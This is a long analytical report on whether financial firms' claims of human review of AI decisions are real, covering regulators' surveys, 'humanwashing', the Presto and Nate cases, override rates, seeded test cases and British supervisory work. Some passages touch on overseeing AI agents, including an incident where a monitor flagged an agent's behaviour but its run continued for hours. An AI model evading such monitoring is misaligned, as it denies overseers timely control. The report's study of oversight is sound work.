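Some of the Australian answers fit this concern. ASIC noticed that firms using AI to select customers for marketing had generally not identified the risk of promoting a product to people it didn't suit. When ASIC prompted them, the firms pointed to existing controls or to a human in the loop. Very few firms mentioned biased models unprompted, but more showed they had considered the problem when ASIC asked about it specifically.

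The firms may have given an answer they thought ASIC would like. Or their first answers may have understated their oversight because they had real safeguards and didn't think to mention them. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by sending the same questions to two randomly chosen groups of firms, with the regulator's name on only one version.

The British results suggest that any pressure on firms to please their regulators has limits. Firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and nearly half said they only partly understood their AI. Neither answer was especially flattering. The risk of punishment for deliberately deceiving a supervisor should also discourage outright lies. But it does little to stop firms from interpreting a vague question generously, because a firm that counts quarterly model tests as a human in the loop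 has not clearly said anything false.

### The benefits of having a reviewer

Human review brings a firm benefits besides its regulator's approval. Customers may find the process more acceptable, and under European law the rules on automated decisions don't apply when a person really takes part in the decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a similar reward. It requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain software used in hiring and promotion, and to publish a summary. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, points out that an employer can properly say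 the law does not apply if managers play the predominant role.

Employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether New York City's law on AI in hiring covers them, says Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law and is quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An employer whose managers nearly always follow the software's ranking could decide that the managers play the main part, and then it would not have to publish an audit.

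This gives employers a motive to overstate their managers' role, but does not show how many do. An employer might also respond to the law by giving managers more power over hiring, which would make its claim true.

### When auditors in New York looked again

The New York State Comptroller's staff later checked how well the city was enforcing the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential issues, DLA Piper reports. The comptroller published this result in December 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

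The difference arose partly because the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and because it relied on complaints to find violations. 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

This audit compared how two public bodies read the same documents, and the 17 issues were only potential ones. It did not check companies' claims of human review against the facts, which limits it as a parallel for finance. The 32 companies had also accepted that the law applied to them, so the sample could not include employers who had wrongly claimed an exemption by citing their managers' involvement. The audit is still relevant to finance because it shows that the number of recorded problems depends heavily on how closely someone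 has looked. A supervisor who reads only a bank's policies may find far fewer problems than a more thorough colleague would.

In August 2026 the comptroller's office criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026). The city's technology office replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. That shows agencies are reporting more, but the city would need to search for unreported tools to know whether the list is complete.

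### Is this "humanwashing"?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are harsher about such claims in *Humanwashing*. They use the term for language about people that presents an AI system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks, and they compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "in the loop" lets companies blur two meanings, so that someone who merely receives information appears to be in control. In early research on remotely operated machines, information travelled from the machine's sensors to a controller, and instructions travelled back, so an operator in the loop could change what the machine did. But keeping a colleague "in the loop" usually means sending her information that she isn't expected to act on.

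They add that systems for making decisions about people usually have no loop. An applicant's data come from many places, and the system's answer does not routinely return to those places. The one real exception they identify is a system that learns from people's feedback, but its purpose is to improve the model, not to oversee individual decisions.

They also doubt that adding a person improves decisions, citing Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies. In that review, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations lost performance when the AI was better than the people and gained when it was not. If this holds in lending, an underwriter could do more harm as the credit model improves. However, beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and a bank with a poor model might still make better decisions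 with an underwriter than without one.

The argument about language is convincing, though incomplete. ASIC found that financial firms use the same phrase for a person who makes a decision and a person who once helped to train a model. Patel gives a related warning from inside the industry in *It's still not magic*, a report for a London banking charity. Human intervention, Patel writes, becomes a "tick-box exercise" if people lack the time, expertise, authority or confidence to challenge the system.

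The accusation that firms overstate human review to look good is harder to support. Wilson and colleagues offer no new data on companies' motives or on how common the practice is. If firms were systematically humanwashing, we would expect them to play down automation when their regulators asked about it, yet British firms reported some automation in more than half of their use cases. Confusion about a vague term would explain most of the Australian answers equally well. ASIC also found that some firms had deliberately made a person accountable for each decision involving AI and had documents to confirm it, so the term sometimes describes a real practice.

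Wilson and colleagues suggest that readers ask what effect the person has on decisions and what work has been done to show it. They regard a human with no evident effect as a likely sign of humanwashing. These are useful questions to ask a bank, but the lack of an evident effect is a poor basis for judging whether its review is real. An underwriter may have none because she confirms everything without reading it, because the model is nearly always right, or because the bank has never measured her work. The research they propose would help separate these cases by surveying people who review AI decisions about how often they override the system, and by observing them at work.

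### When companies hide the people

Some companies have done the opposite of humanwashing by presenting people's work as AI. The best-documented example is Presto Automation, which sold American restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. It told investors that the system's "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, which most readers would have taken to mean that people helped with fewer than 5% of orders.

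The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had counted only interventions by restaurant staff. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how workers in countries including the Philippines and India entered every order in the original version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% in a later version. One executive had warned colleagues that investors did not know the "AI is doing NONE of the work". At other restaurants, Presto used another company's technology and passed on that supplier's figures without verifying them. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

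American prosecutors have made a similar accusation against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. He told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases. The indictment alleges that its true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Saniger raised more than $40 million and restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate. The law presumes him innocent unless prosecutors prove these allegations.

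The hidden workers at both companies did the task themselves rather than checking an AI's decisions, and neither company was a bank. But a bank could unknowingly buy a similar service. If a supplier sells an "automated" check of payslips but has contractors read the difficult ones, the bank might report no human involvement in a process that relies on people.

The two cases also show that the audience affects the direction of the bias. Investors tend to reward automation, while regulators want to hear about human review. A bank might tell shareholders that AI resolves 90% of its money-laundering alerts and tell its regulator that analysts review every case. Both statements could be accurate, depending on what the bank counts as a case. Readers can sometimes detect the bias by comparing a firm's annual report with what it says about oversight elsewhere.

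### Checks that nobody records

Firms may also miss some of the review their own staff do. In Germany, parents on parental leave got a mortgage after a bank employee suggested processing their application manually. A survey about how the credit model works would probably miss her suggestion, since she was not one of the model's official reviewers. Surveys would probably also miss a cashier who mentions an odd deposit to a colleague, or an underwriter who telephones an applicant and records only the final decision.

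Unrecorded checks, such as phone calls, could be common in small firms, where one person may know most of the customers. They are hard to count because a missing record is equally consistent with no check at all. A cautious compliance officer who cannot prove to a supervisor that the calls took place might think it safer to leave them out and report the firm's decisions as automated.

### Could a reader correct the figures?

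To correct a reported rate, a reader would need to know how often firms claim review that does not take place and how often they fail to report review that does. An inspector could estimate both by checking a random sample of systems from each group:

*real rate = share claimed × share of claims confirmed + share not claimed × share found to have review anyway*

If firms claim human review for 90% of their systems, and an inspector confirms 60% of those claims but finds unreported review in 20% of the other systems, the real rate is 56% (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20). The inspector would have to define review beforehand, or the 60% would be as open to interpretation as the original claims.

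None of the cases above supplies these numbers for financial firms. ASIC found that "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements, but did not publish how many systems used each one. The SEC checked Presto's claim of more than 95% against the facts, but that was a single company that took restaurant orders. The New York auditors' ratio of 17 to one concerns the thoroughness of a city department, so it can't be used to scale up the problems a bank reports. Self-selection, a regulator's name on the form, legal incentives and unrecorded checks could plausibly affect firms' answers, but this evidence doesn't measure their effects. Readers therefore have good reason to discount a high reported rate of human review, but no sound basis for deciding by how much.

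## Which records and tests would show that review is real?

A firm that wants people to believe its oversight rate needs better evidence than signed-off cases. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, has addressed a similar problem with managers' reviews of accounts. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) says that checking that a manager signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. An auditor also cannot infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts.

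A bank's existing records can show whether careful review was possible and whether staff appear to have done it. To find out whether staff catch mistakes, the bank has to test them on cases where it knows or can establish the right answer.

### Staffing arithmetic

Suppose a bank's 12 analysts each have six working hours a day and together face 8,640 alerts. Their combined 72 hours allow 30 seconds per alert. If a proper check takes six minutes, they can check 720 alerts a day, about 8%. The bank could still report that its analysts closed all 8,640.

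An outsider can calculate the time available per case from the number of cases, the number of reviewers and their working hours. The result can prove that careful review of every case was impossible, but not that it happened, because analysts with plenty of time may not use it. At CommunityBank of Texas, three analysts struggled to review 100 alerts a day each, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021). If each analyst had six working hours a day, that would leave 3.6 minutes per alert.

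A bank can improve this figure without hiring anyone by producing fewer alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring system generated. An employee noted that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. The calculation is therefore informative only if the bank also discloses any caps and how many alerts it would have had without them.

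### Time, files and written reasons

The average time per case can mislead. If analysts closed 90% of cases in 30 seconds and spent about 45 minutes on each of the others, the average would be about five minutes. The share of cases closed in under a minute is more revealing, but recorded time can still include time not spent on review. An analyst may leave a file open while she takes a break, and if her manager sets a three-minute minimum, she can wait three minutes before clicking "confirm".

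A short review can also be mistaken for an efficient one. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts checking an AI-drafted brief against company filings. One takes 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other takes six minutes and misses both. He argues that nobody should report the time saved without also reporting the number of errors that remain.

Logs of which documents a reviewer opened are stronger evidence of review than a sign-off. An underwriter who refuses an applicant without opening the credit file cannot have noticed another person's debts in it. But an underwriter who opens the file may still miss them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. It reports that they were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic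 checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. An underwriter could likewise open every document and never compare the address on the debts with the applicant's own. Staff who know that managers count opened files can also click through all of them without reading them.

Written reasons are better evidence of what the reviewer thought. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, asks firms to log each override and the reasons for it. This log is useful but incomplete, because a reviewer who confirms every decision never has to write a reason. The bank should also ask for reasons in a random sample of confirmations, and check whether they mention facts that were not in the system's summary. Staff can paste in stock phrases or have a language model write a different plausible reason for every case, so even varied wording is weak evidence of thought.

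### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The override rate mixes the reviewer's performance with the system's:

*override rate = error share × detection rate + correct share × false-override rate*

The error share is the proportion of the system's outputs that are wrong, and the false-override rate is the proportion of correct outputs that reviewers change. Two banks can differ widely on both measures and still report the same override rate of 1%.

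| Per 10,000 reviewed cases | Good system, alert reviewers | Bad system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Wrong outputs caught | 90 (90%) | 100 (10%) |
| Correct outputs overridden | about 10 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 10 | 900 |

Knowing the system's error rate helps, but an override rate that matches it does not show that review is real. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who overrides 1% of cases at random will match the error rate but catch almost none of the errors.

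An override rate of zero is easier to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That judgment is fair only if the reviewer has handled enough cases. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who handles 100 cases has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors. After 300 cases the chance is about 5%, so zero overrides become hard to excuse.

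Reviewers could easily meet a target for overrides by changing a few harmless cases each week. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

### Seeded test cases

Placing cases with known errors in the queue directly measures how often reviewers catch errors. American airport security does this by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite both as models for testing the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. They found no published test of that kind.

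Suppose a lender inserts 60 mistaken recommendations into the cases referred to its underwriters, and the underwriters catch 45, or 75%. Another 60 cases of the same difficulty would probably give a slightly different result, so the lender should publish a confidence interval. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is about 63% to 84%. If the underwriters catch 40 of 60 the following year, the lender has little evidence that they have become worse. If they caught 450 of 600, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 78%.

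The total can hide a serious weakness. The 60 cases might consist of 20 with a miscalculated income, 20 with a forged payslip and 20 with another person's debts in the file. If the underwriters catch 19, 17 and 9 of these, the total is still 45, but they miss 11 of the 20 files with another person's debts.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for seeded errors being easier to spot than real ones. A lender that wants a good score can choose easy errors or warn its staff in advance. Even an honest test probably overstates detection, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The lender also needs to include similar cases without errors, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends for its test sets. Otherwise an underwriter could get a perfect score by overriding everything.

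Seeds placed in the analysts' queue test only the analysts. Pistillo and colleagues propose spreading seeds across all of a system's activity and counting how many get past both the software and the people. At the bank whose monitoring raises alerts on 60% of laundering accounts, analysts who catch 75% of the seeds in their queue would catch only 45% of seeds placed among all accounts.

### A second reviewer who does not know the answer

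In a blind second review, another employee decides a sample of finished cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The bank then investigates the disagreements. Unlike seeding, this method uses real errors, and it can show how often the system and the first reviewer are each wrong. PCAOB auditors do something similar, though not blind, when they repeat a manager's analysis and compare the results.

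Rechecking closed cases can reveal failures that a completion rate doesn't show. By the end of 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had a backlog of unreviewed alerts, according to NYDFS's *Coinbase Consent Order* (2023). It hired more than a thousand outside workers to clear the backlog. An audit firm then checked about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, and more than half failed, as Mondaq's *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures* reports. For one contractor, 96% of the sampled alerts failed. Before the audit firm's check, Coinbase could have counted all of these alerts as reviewed by a person.

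To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, a bank needs about 300 randomly chosen cases with no errors. Lijo gives the general rule for the sample size as roughly three divided by the error rate the bank wants to rule out. If a bank checks only 20 files and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 14%.

A second reviewer can miss the same errors as the first. If both see the same muddled credit file and neither can call the applicant, they will probably agree on the wrong answer. Having the second reviewer make fresh enquiries in a sample of cases would help, though it costs more.

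The value of a second review also depends on who does it. The PCAOB considers testers less objective if they report to the people who run the control. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the monitoring system also prepared its validation. Using outsiders does not guarantee a sound review either, since outside examiners approved CommunityBank's anti-money-laundering programme during the five years in which it was deficient.

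### Looking at the cases nobody reviewed

The tests so far mostly cover cases that reach a person. To learn what the system fails to send, U.S. Bank used below-threshold testing, in which investigators examined a sample of activity just short of raising an alert. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions in these samples had led to a suspicious activity report over the past year. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN found that when the bank later re-examined part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity it had missed because it limited alerts.

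A high share of reports in such a sample is strong evidence that the threshold is in the wrong place, but a low share is weaker evidence that the system works, because laundering that doesn't resemble the patterns in the bank's rules may be far below the threshold. A bank can also get a low share by sampling a little further below the threshold. Back-testing runs the rules on past transactions to check whether they would have flagged customers the bank has since found suspicious. In *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation*, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) expects back-testing and wants sufficiently independent people to validate the models.

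Random sampling finds more mistakes in lending than in money-laundering monitoring. In the invented monitoring system, 200 of the 994,000 accounts without alerts are laundering money, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none of them. The invented credit model makes 30,000 mistakes in the 920,000 applications it decides alone, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 33 mistakes.

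A bank can also compare the outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record, for each AI output, whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had and when they were found. A bank could keep the same record for loans. But the software refers the hardest applications to underwriters, so a simple comparison would make them look worse than they are. The bank would also need to search equally hard for errors in both groups, because a less thorough search would find fewer of them.

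Random assignment would make the comparison fair. The lender that refuses everyone with an estimated default risk above 15% could instead send a random half of applicants between 15% and 17% to its underwriters. If the underwriters approve some of them, the lender can see who repays and whether those loans earn enough to cover the cost of the review. No applicant in that range would be worse off, since the old rule refused them all.

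The lender still learns nothing about people whom both the software and the underwriters refuse. To find out, it could approve a few of them at random. On its earlier figures, a loan to someone with a 16% risk loses £240 on average, so 100 such loans would cost £24,000. About 16 of the borrowers would default, which would seriously harm them and is a good reason to keep the experiment small and close to the cut-off.

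### Seeding errors without harming customers

A bank can test its reviewers with an invented customer, or with a closed case in which it has changed the identifying details and added a known error. It should not plant an error in a real customer's pending application, because an underwriter who misses it would refuse that customer a loan because of a test. Someone outside the review team needs a list of the test cases so they can stop each one before the bank sends money, freezes an account or reports suspected money laundering to the authorities. They also need to keep the cases out of the model's training data.

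Good reviewers are harder to test because an underwriter who doubts a file may phone the applicant. A convincing test therefore needs someone to answer as the applicant. Otherwise, it penalises reviewers for the kind of enquiry that makes human review worthwhile.

Test cases take staff time away from real customers, but the amount can be small. The lender with 1,000 referrals a month could spread 60 seeded errors and 60 clean cases over a year. These 120 cases would make up about 1% of the queue and, at half an hour each, take 60 hours.

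Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which cases are involved. The ICO's toolkit lists a more aggressive test, "mystery shopping", in which the firm gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This could reveal whether reviewers give way under pressure, but it could also teach them to distrust their own files. According to Data Protection Report's summary of ICO guidance, reviewers also need to be confident that their employer will not punish them for overriding the system. If missing one seeded error costs an analyst her bonus, she may start overriding anything doubtful, which would show up as overrides of clean cases.

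### The figures a firm would have to publish

A firm could make its oversight rate meaningful with five sets of figures for each important system. The table gives these figures for the credit model at the invented bank, where underwriters really examine three-quarters of the files they receive.

| What the bank publishes | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions a year, and how many a person reviewed before they took effect | 1,000,000; 80,000 |
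| Median time per reviewed case, and share closed in under a minute | 10 minutes; 25% |
| Share of the system's outputs that were wrong, among reviewed cases and among the rest, from blind checks of random samples | 25%; 3.3% |
| Override rate | 11% |
| Seeded errors caught, and clean test cases wrongly overridden | 27 of 60; 0 of 60 |

For fraud and money laundering, the bank should also report how long cases wait. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from an action to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A bank that published only the time from alert to review could make its oversight look faster than it was. The bank might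 need to give some money-laundering results to its supervisor in confidence, since publishing them could help criminals avoid detection.

A reader can use the table to calculate the share of all the model's errors that the review catches. If underwriters catch real errors as often as seeded ones, that share is 18%, as in the earlier example. The test used only 60 seeded errors, so allowing for chance, the share is between about 13% and 23%.

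## How do supervisors check the claim, and what have they found?

Financial supervisors have published a good deal about how firms say they oversee AI, but very little about whether human overseers catch mistakes. The main exception is anti-money-laundering work, where American examiners read individual cases. In Britain, most of the published work consists of document reviews, discussions with firms and collections of examples.

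### Seven ways to check one claim

A lender might tell its supervisor that underwriters properly assess all 1,000 applications its software refers to them each month. The supervisor can check this in seven ways, listed here roughly from the least expensive and revealing to the most.

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to check the claim, but it collects the lender's own answers and cannot show that they are true. If many firms answer the same questions, the supervisor can pick out unusual ones, such as a lender with five times as many referrals per underwriter as its rivals.

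Supervisors can use a document request to obtain policies, staffing plans and committee papers. These show how the review is meant to work, and they sometimes contradict each other. A firm can also be franker in internal papers than in what it writes for a regulator. ASIC, the Australian regulator, learned from one such paper that a firm's staff considered its credit model a black box.

In an interview and walkthrough, an underwriter takes one application from referral to decision and explains each step. The supervisor might discover that the credit file is in a separate program the underwriter rarely opens, or that the underwriter needs a manager's permission to approve anyone. But the lender usually chooses who demonstrates, and most people work carefully when a supervisor is sitting beside them.

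File sampling avoids that problem because the cases are already finished. If the supervisor picks 60 of the month's referrals and finds that underwriters confirmed 18 of them without opening the credit file, the lender's claim is doubtful. The supervisor has to choose the files, since a lender asked to supply 60 examples will pick good ones. Even then, the supervisor sees only what the underwriter recorded and may miss a useful phone call.

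During an on-site inspection, a team can spend days or weeks searching the logs for all 1,000 referrals, watching the queue at its busiest hour and talking to underwriters without their manager. Inspectors could also insert test cases with known errors. But inspections can miss problems. Examiners approved the anti-money-laundering programme at CommunityBank of Texas throughout the five years it was deficient.

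British law allows the financial regulators to require a report from a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm, at the inspected firm's expense. This outside expert has more time and could decide several hundred cases again and compare the results. When an audit firm rechecked a sample of cleared alerts at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, more than half failed.

In enforcement cases, the authorities can obtain emails and testimony that show what managers knew. FinCEN, for example, quoted a U.S. Bank employee on how staffing levels determined the number of alerts. But a case usually ends years after the events, and because it concerns a firm that the authorities already suspected, it is poor evidence of how other firms behave.

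A supervisor learns whether human review works only if somebody compares the reviewers' decisions with the right answers, or at least judges whether those decisions were reasonable. A more intrusive method does not necessarily include this test, since inspectors could spend three weeks in a bank's offices just reading its policies.

### When the Bank of England compared policies with inventories

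The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, has detailed expectations for how banks manage their models. Under the five principles of *Supervisory Statement 1/23*, in effect since May 2024, banks should identify and classify their models, govern them, develop and use them carefully, have independent people validate them, and limit the harm when they fail.

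According to *AI in Financial Services*, a guide to the British rules by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA has no equivalent standard for the firms that it alone supervises, but it expects them to be similarly rigorous under more general requirements. Payment companies and many consumer lenders therefore make large numbers of automated decisions without a detailed standard for their models.

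In 2025 the PRA reviewed how banks governed their AI models. It presented the results to 21 firms at two meetings that October (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe cases where a bank's policy did not match its inventory, the list of models it uses. For example, a policy might class every AI model as at least medium complexity while the inventory listed some as low.

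The mismatch matters because banks often told the PRA that how often they monitored a model depended on its class, so a model in too low a class could get fewer checks. The PRA also thought that banks were not monitoring AI models often enough. Six months between checks may be too long for a model that adjusts itself to new data. At a lender with 10,000 applications a month, such a model could make 60,000 decisions before anyone noticed a fault.

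Banks use explanation tools to show which factors influenced a model's result. The common tools assume that these factors are unrelated to each other, but in real data they seldom are. For instance, people with higher incomes tend to have larger bank balances. In a test that the PRA presented, some of the tools' rankings placed a factor second when its true position was 35th. An underwriter who trusted such a ranking could spend her ten minutes checking the wrong document.

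The PRA found the mismatches by comparing one document with another, which is a stronger check than a survey. But its published findings cover models and the paperwork around them, not what employees did with individual cases.

Supervising AI through model-risk rules has a general limit, which is that reviewers examine the model as a whole and may not check individual decisions. American banks worked for years under similar guidance, SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with enough independence and influence should question a model's assumptions and performance. A bank could have an excellent team doing this validation without anyone reading a refusal before it goes out.

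The Bank of England (2026) held three other roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that traditional validation would become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread, and participants also raised doubts about the human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the outcomes of whole systems and on setting limits for them. Banks have a financial interest in this argument because they could employ fewer reviewers, but it is still reasonable, because a supervisor can verify a measured error rate more easily than whether an underwriter is paying attention.

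### The five roles in the Mills Review

The FCA published the Mills Review in July 2026. Sheldon Mills, who led it, describes a range of autonomy in terms of five roles a person can have.

| Role | Division of work | Closest usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool for a defined task | In the loop |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | In the loop |
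| Consultant | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | In the loop, if the person decides |
| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions and the person authorises key steps | In the loop for those steps |
| Observer | The AI acts within limits set in advance and the person monitors the outcomes | On the loop |

A supervisor learns more by asking what role staff play than by asking whether humans oversee the decisions. If a bank's staff were approvers for loans and observers for card payments, the supervisor would know roughly where to look for reviewed cases.

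The middle role is ambiguous. In the review's diagram, the AI leads and the person gives guidance, for example by stating preferences for a plan to switch accounts. In the executive summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the person decides. A bank could call its staff consultants under either version, but the staff control the outcome only under the second.

Mills expects firms to move towards the observer role by 2030, but some already fit his definition of it. A conventional card-fraud model, for example, acts within limits that people have set, while staff monitor the results. In the 2026 British survey, 46% of firms reported agents that act within predefined rules, and many of these may work the same way. Mills also warns that companies use "agentic" loosely, sometimes for old rules-based software with little autonomy. Supervisors looking for decisions that nobody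 reviews should therefore ask what each system does, whatever the firm calls it.

Human oversight "is not a simple safeguard", Mills writes in the review, because it weakens when people are overloaded, lack the right information or accept the system's output too readily. He wants firms to decide where they need human approval, what the reviewer should see, and how to record any challenge to the system. For higher-risk uses, a check before launch is not enough. The law firm Freshfields (2026) expects supervisors to look more closely at whether firms' AI controls work in practice.

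Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Mills believes this works well for the first three roles. It could work less well when people only approve or observe, because opaque models that change over time may make it harder to identify the person responsible. He reaches a similar view of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. When software makes thousands of small decisions for a customer, the firm may struggle to show that the customer understood and agreed to them.

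Because executives are personally accountable, supervisors can test a claim of human review by asking the responsible executive how she knows the review works. A monthly report showing only that underwriters completed every referral is weak evidence, and one that includes the results of test cases is much better. But Addleshaw Goddard notes that regulators have not assigned AI to a particular executive role. It generally falls to the head of operations or the head of risk, so a supervisor may first have to establish whom to ask.

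The Mills Review drew on 140 written submissions, consumer research, and meetings with firms, academics and other regulators; it was not an inspection. Mills writes that firms have mostly kept humans in the loop, and that most use of agents is still limited and subject to human oversight. His footnote to the second statement cites the 2024 British survey, which collected firms' own answers. Mills notes that agents were almost absent from such surveys at the time. The second statement seems to rest on what firms reported, but readers could easily quote it as a regulator's finding.

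### Pressure from Parliament

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise Britain's financial authorities, concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI in finance. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on the Consumer Duty and on senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes.

The committee cannot make rules, but the regulators had to respond to it. The FCA maintained that its existing rules were sufficient and promised examples of good and poor practice. Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reopened the AI Input Zone, an online survey, in May to collect examples. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected the resulting publication to serve as the FCA's practical benchmark.

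### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) appeared on 19 October. Its three main subjects are the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Human review is relevant to all three because a vulnerable customer may need someone who can depart from the standard answer, an accountable executive needs to know whether staff can challenge a system, and a bank whose model fails needs people who can still do the work.

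The FCA took its examples from its supervisory work, its discussions with industry, and schemes in which firms try out AI with its help. Poor practice that a supervisor found by reading a firm's files is stronger evidence than a firm's description of its own good practice, which is another self-report. Either kind of example shows that a practice exists somewhere, but not that it is common.

O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reported that such overreliance was one of the FCA's concerns. Most firms in the 2026 British survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about the AI systems they bought. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) had warned in April that firms risk enforcement if they cannot produce evidence that they tested, validated or oversaw an outside company's model. To answer a question about human review,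 a bank that uses a supplier's fraud model therefore needs records of what its own analysts did, rather than the supplier's marketing material.

Lawyers expect tougher supervision. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples and to be ready to show how they meet its expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predicts that the FCA will act against AI failings across the industry.

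### Are the expectations clear enough?

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the FCA's findings give little indication of what the regulator expects. His article, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), is about the gap that AI exposes in senior managers' accountability.

The complaint is persuasive when applied to human review. A lender told to have "effective oversight" may not know whether ten minutes per file is enough, whether underwriters must be able to phone the applicant, or what share of the model's mistakes they should catch. If the FCA has not answered such questions in advance, it will find it harder to show that a lender fell short, and an executive who may be personally liable will find it harder to know when she has done enough.

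The ICO's audit toolkit suggests that firms write a test plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable margin of error, and that they report the results to senior management. Firms should also check that reviews happen at the right stage and as instructed. An auditor can ask for the test plan and check whether the firm followed it.

The case against precise rules is that firms would aim to meet a required number instead of reviewing decisions carefully. A standard that suits a mortgage decision would also be absurd for a £20 card payment. Many firms also do not want detailed rules. Most participants at the Bank of England's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed guidance on AI. Some wanted supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice, and the FCA has since done so.

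The FCA could meet much of Rundle's objection without setting a universal pass mark. It could expect firms to measure what share of the mistakes in important systems their reviewers catch, choose a target and defend it. A lender might have a good explanation for a 50% detection rate, but it would be expected to know the rate.

### AI Live Testing and the statement on agents

The FCA looks more closely at AI in use through AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms deploy AI systems under its supervision. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and began working with the first in October 2025. It promised to publish an evaluation at the end of the process, after about 12 months.

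Such a scheme is a good opportunity to test human review. The FCA could ask a participating lender to put mistaken recommendations in its underwriters' queue, then change the screen or the workload and repeat the test. The results would be less useful as a guide to the whole industry, because firms apply to take part and a firm that neglects its review queue is unlikely to apply. The scheme is also small, with perhaps 10 to 20 firms in total.

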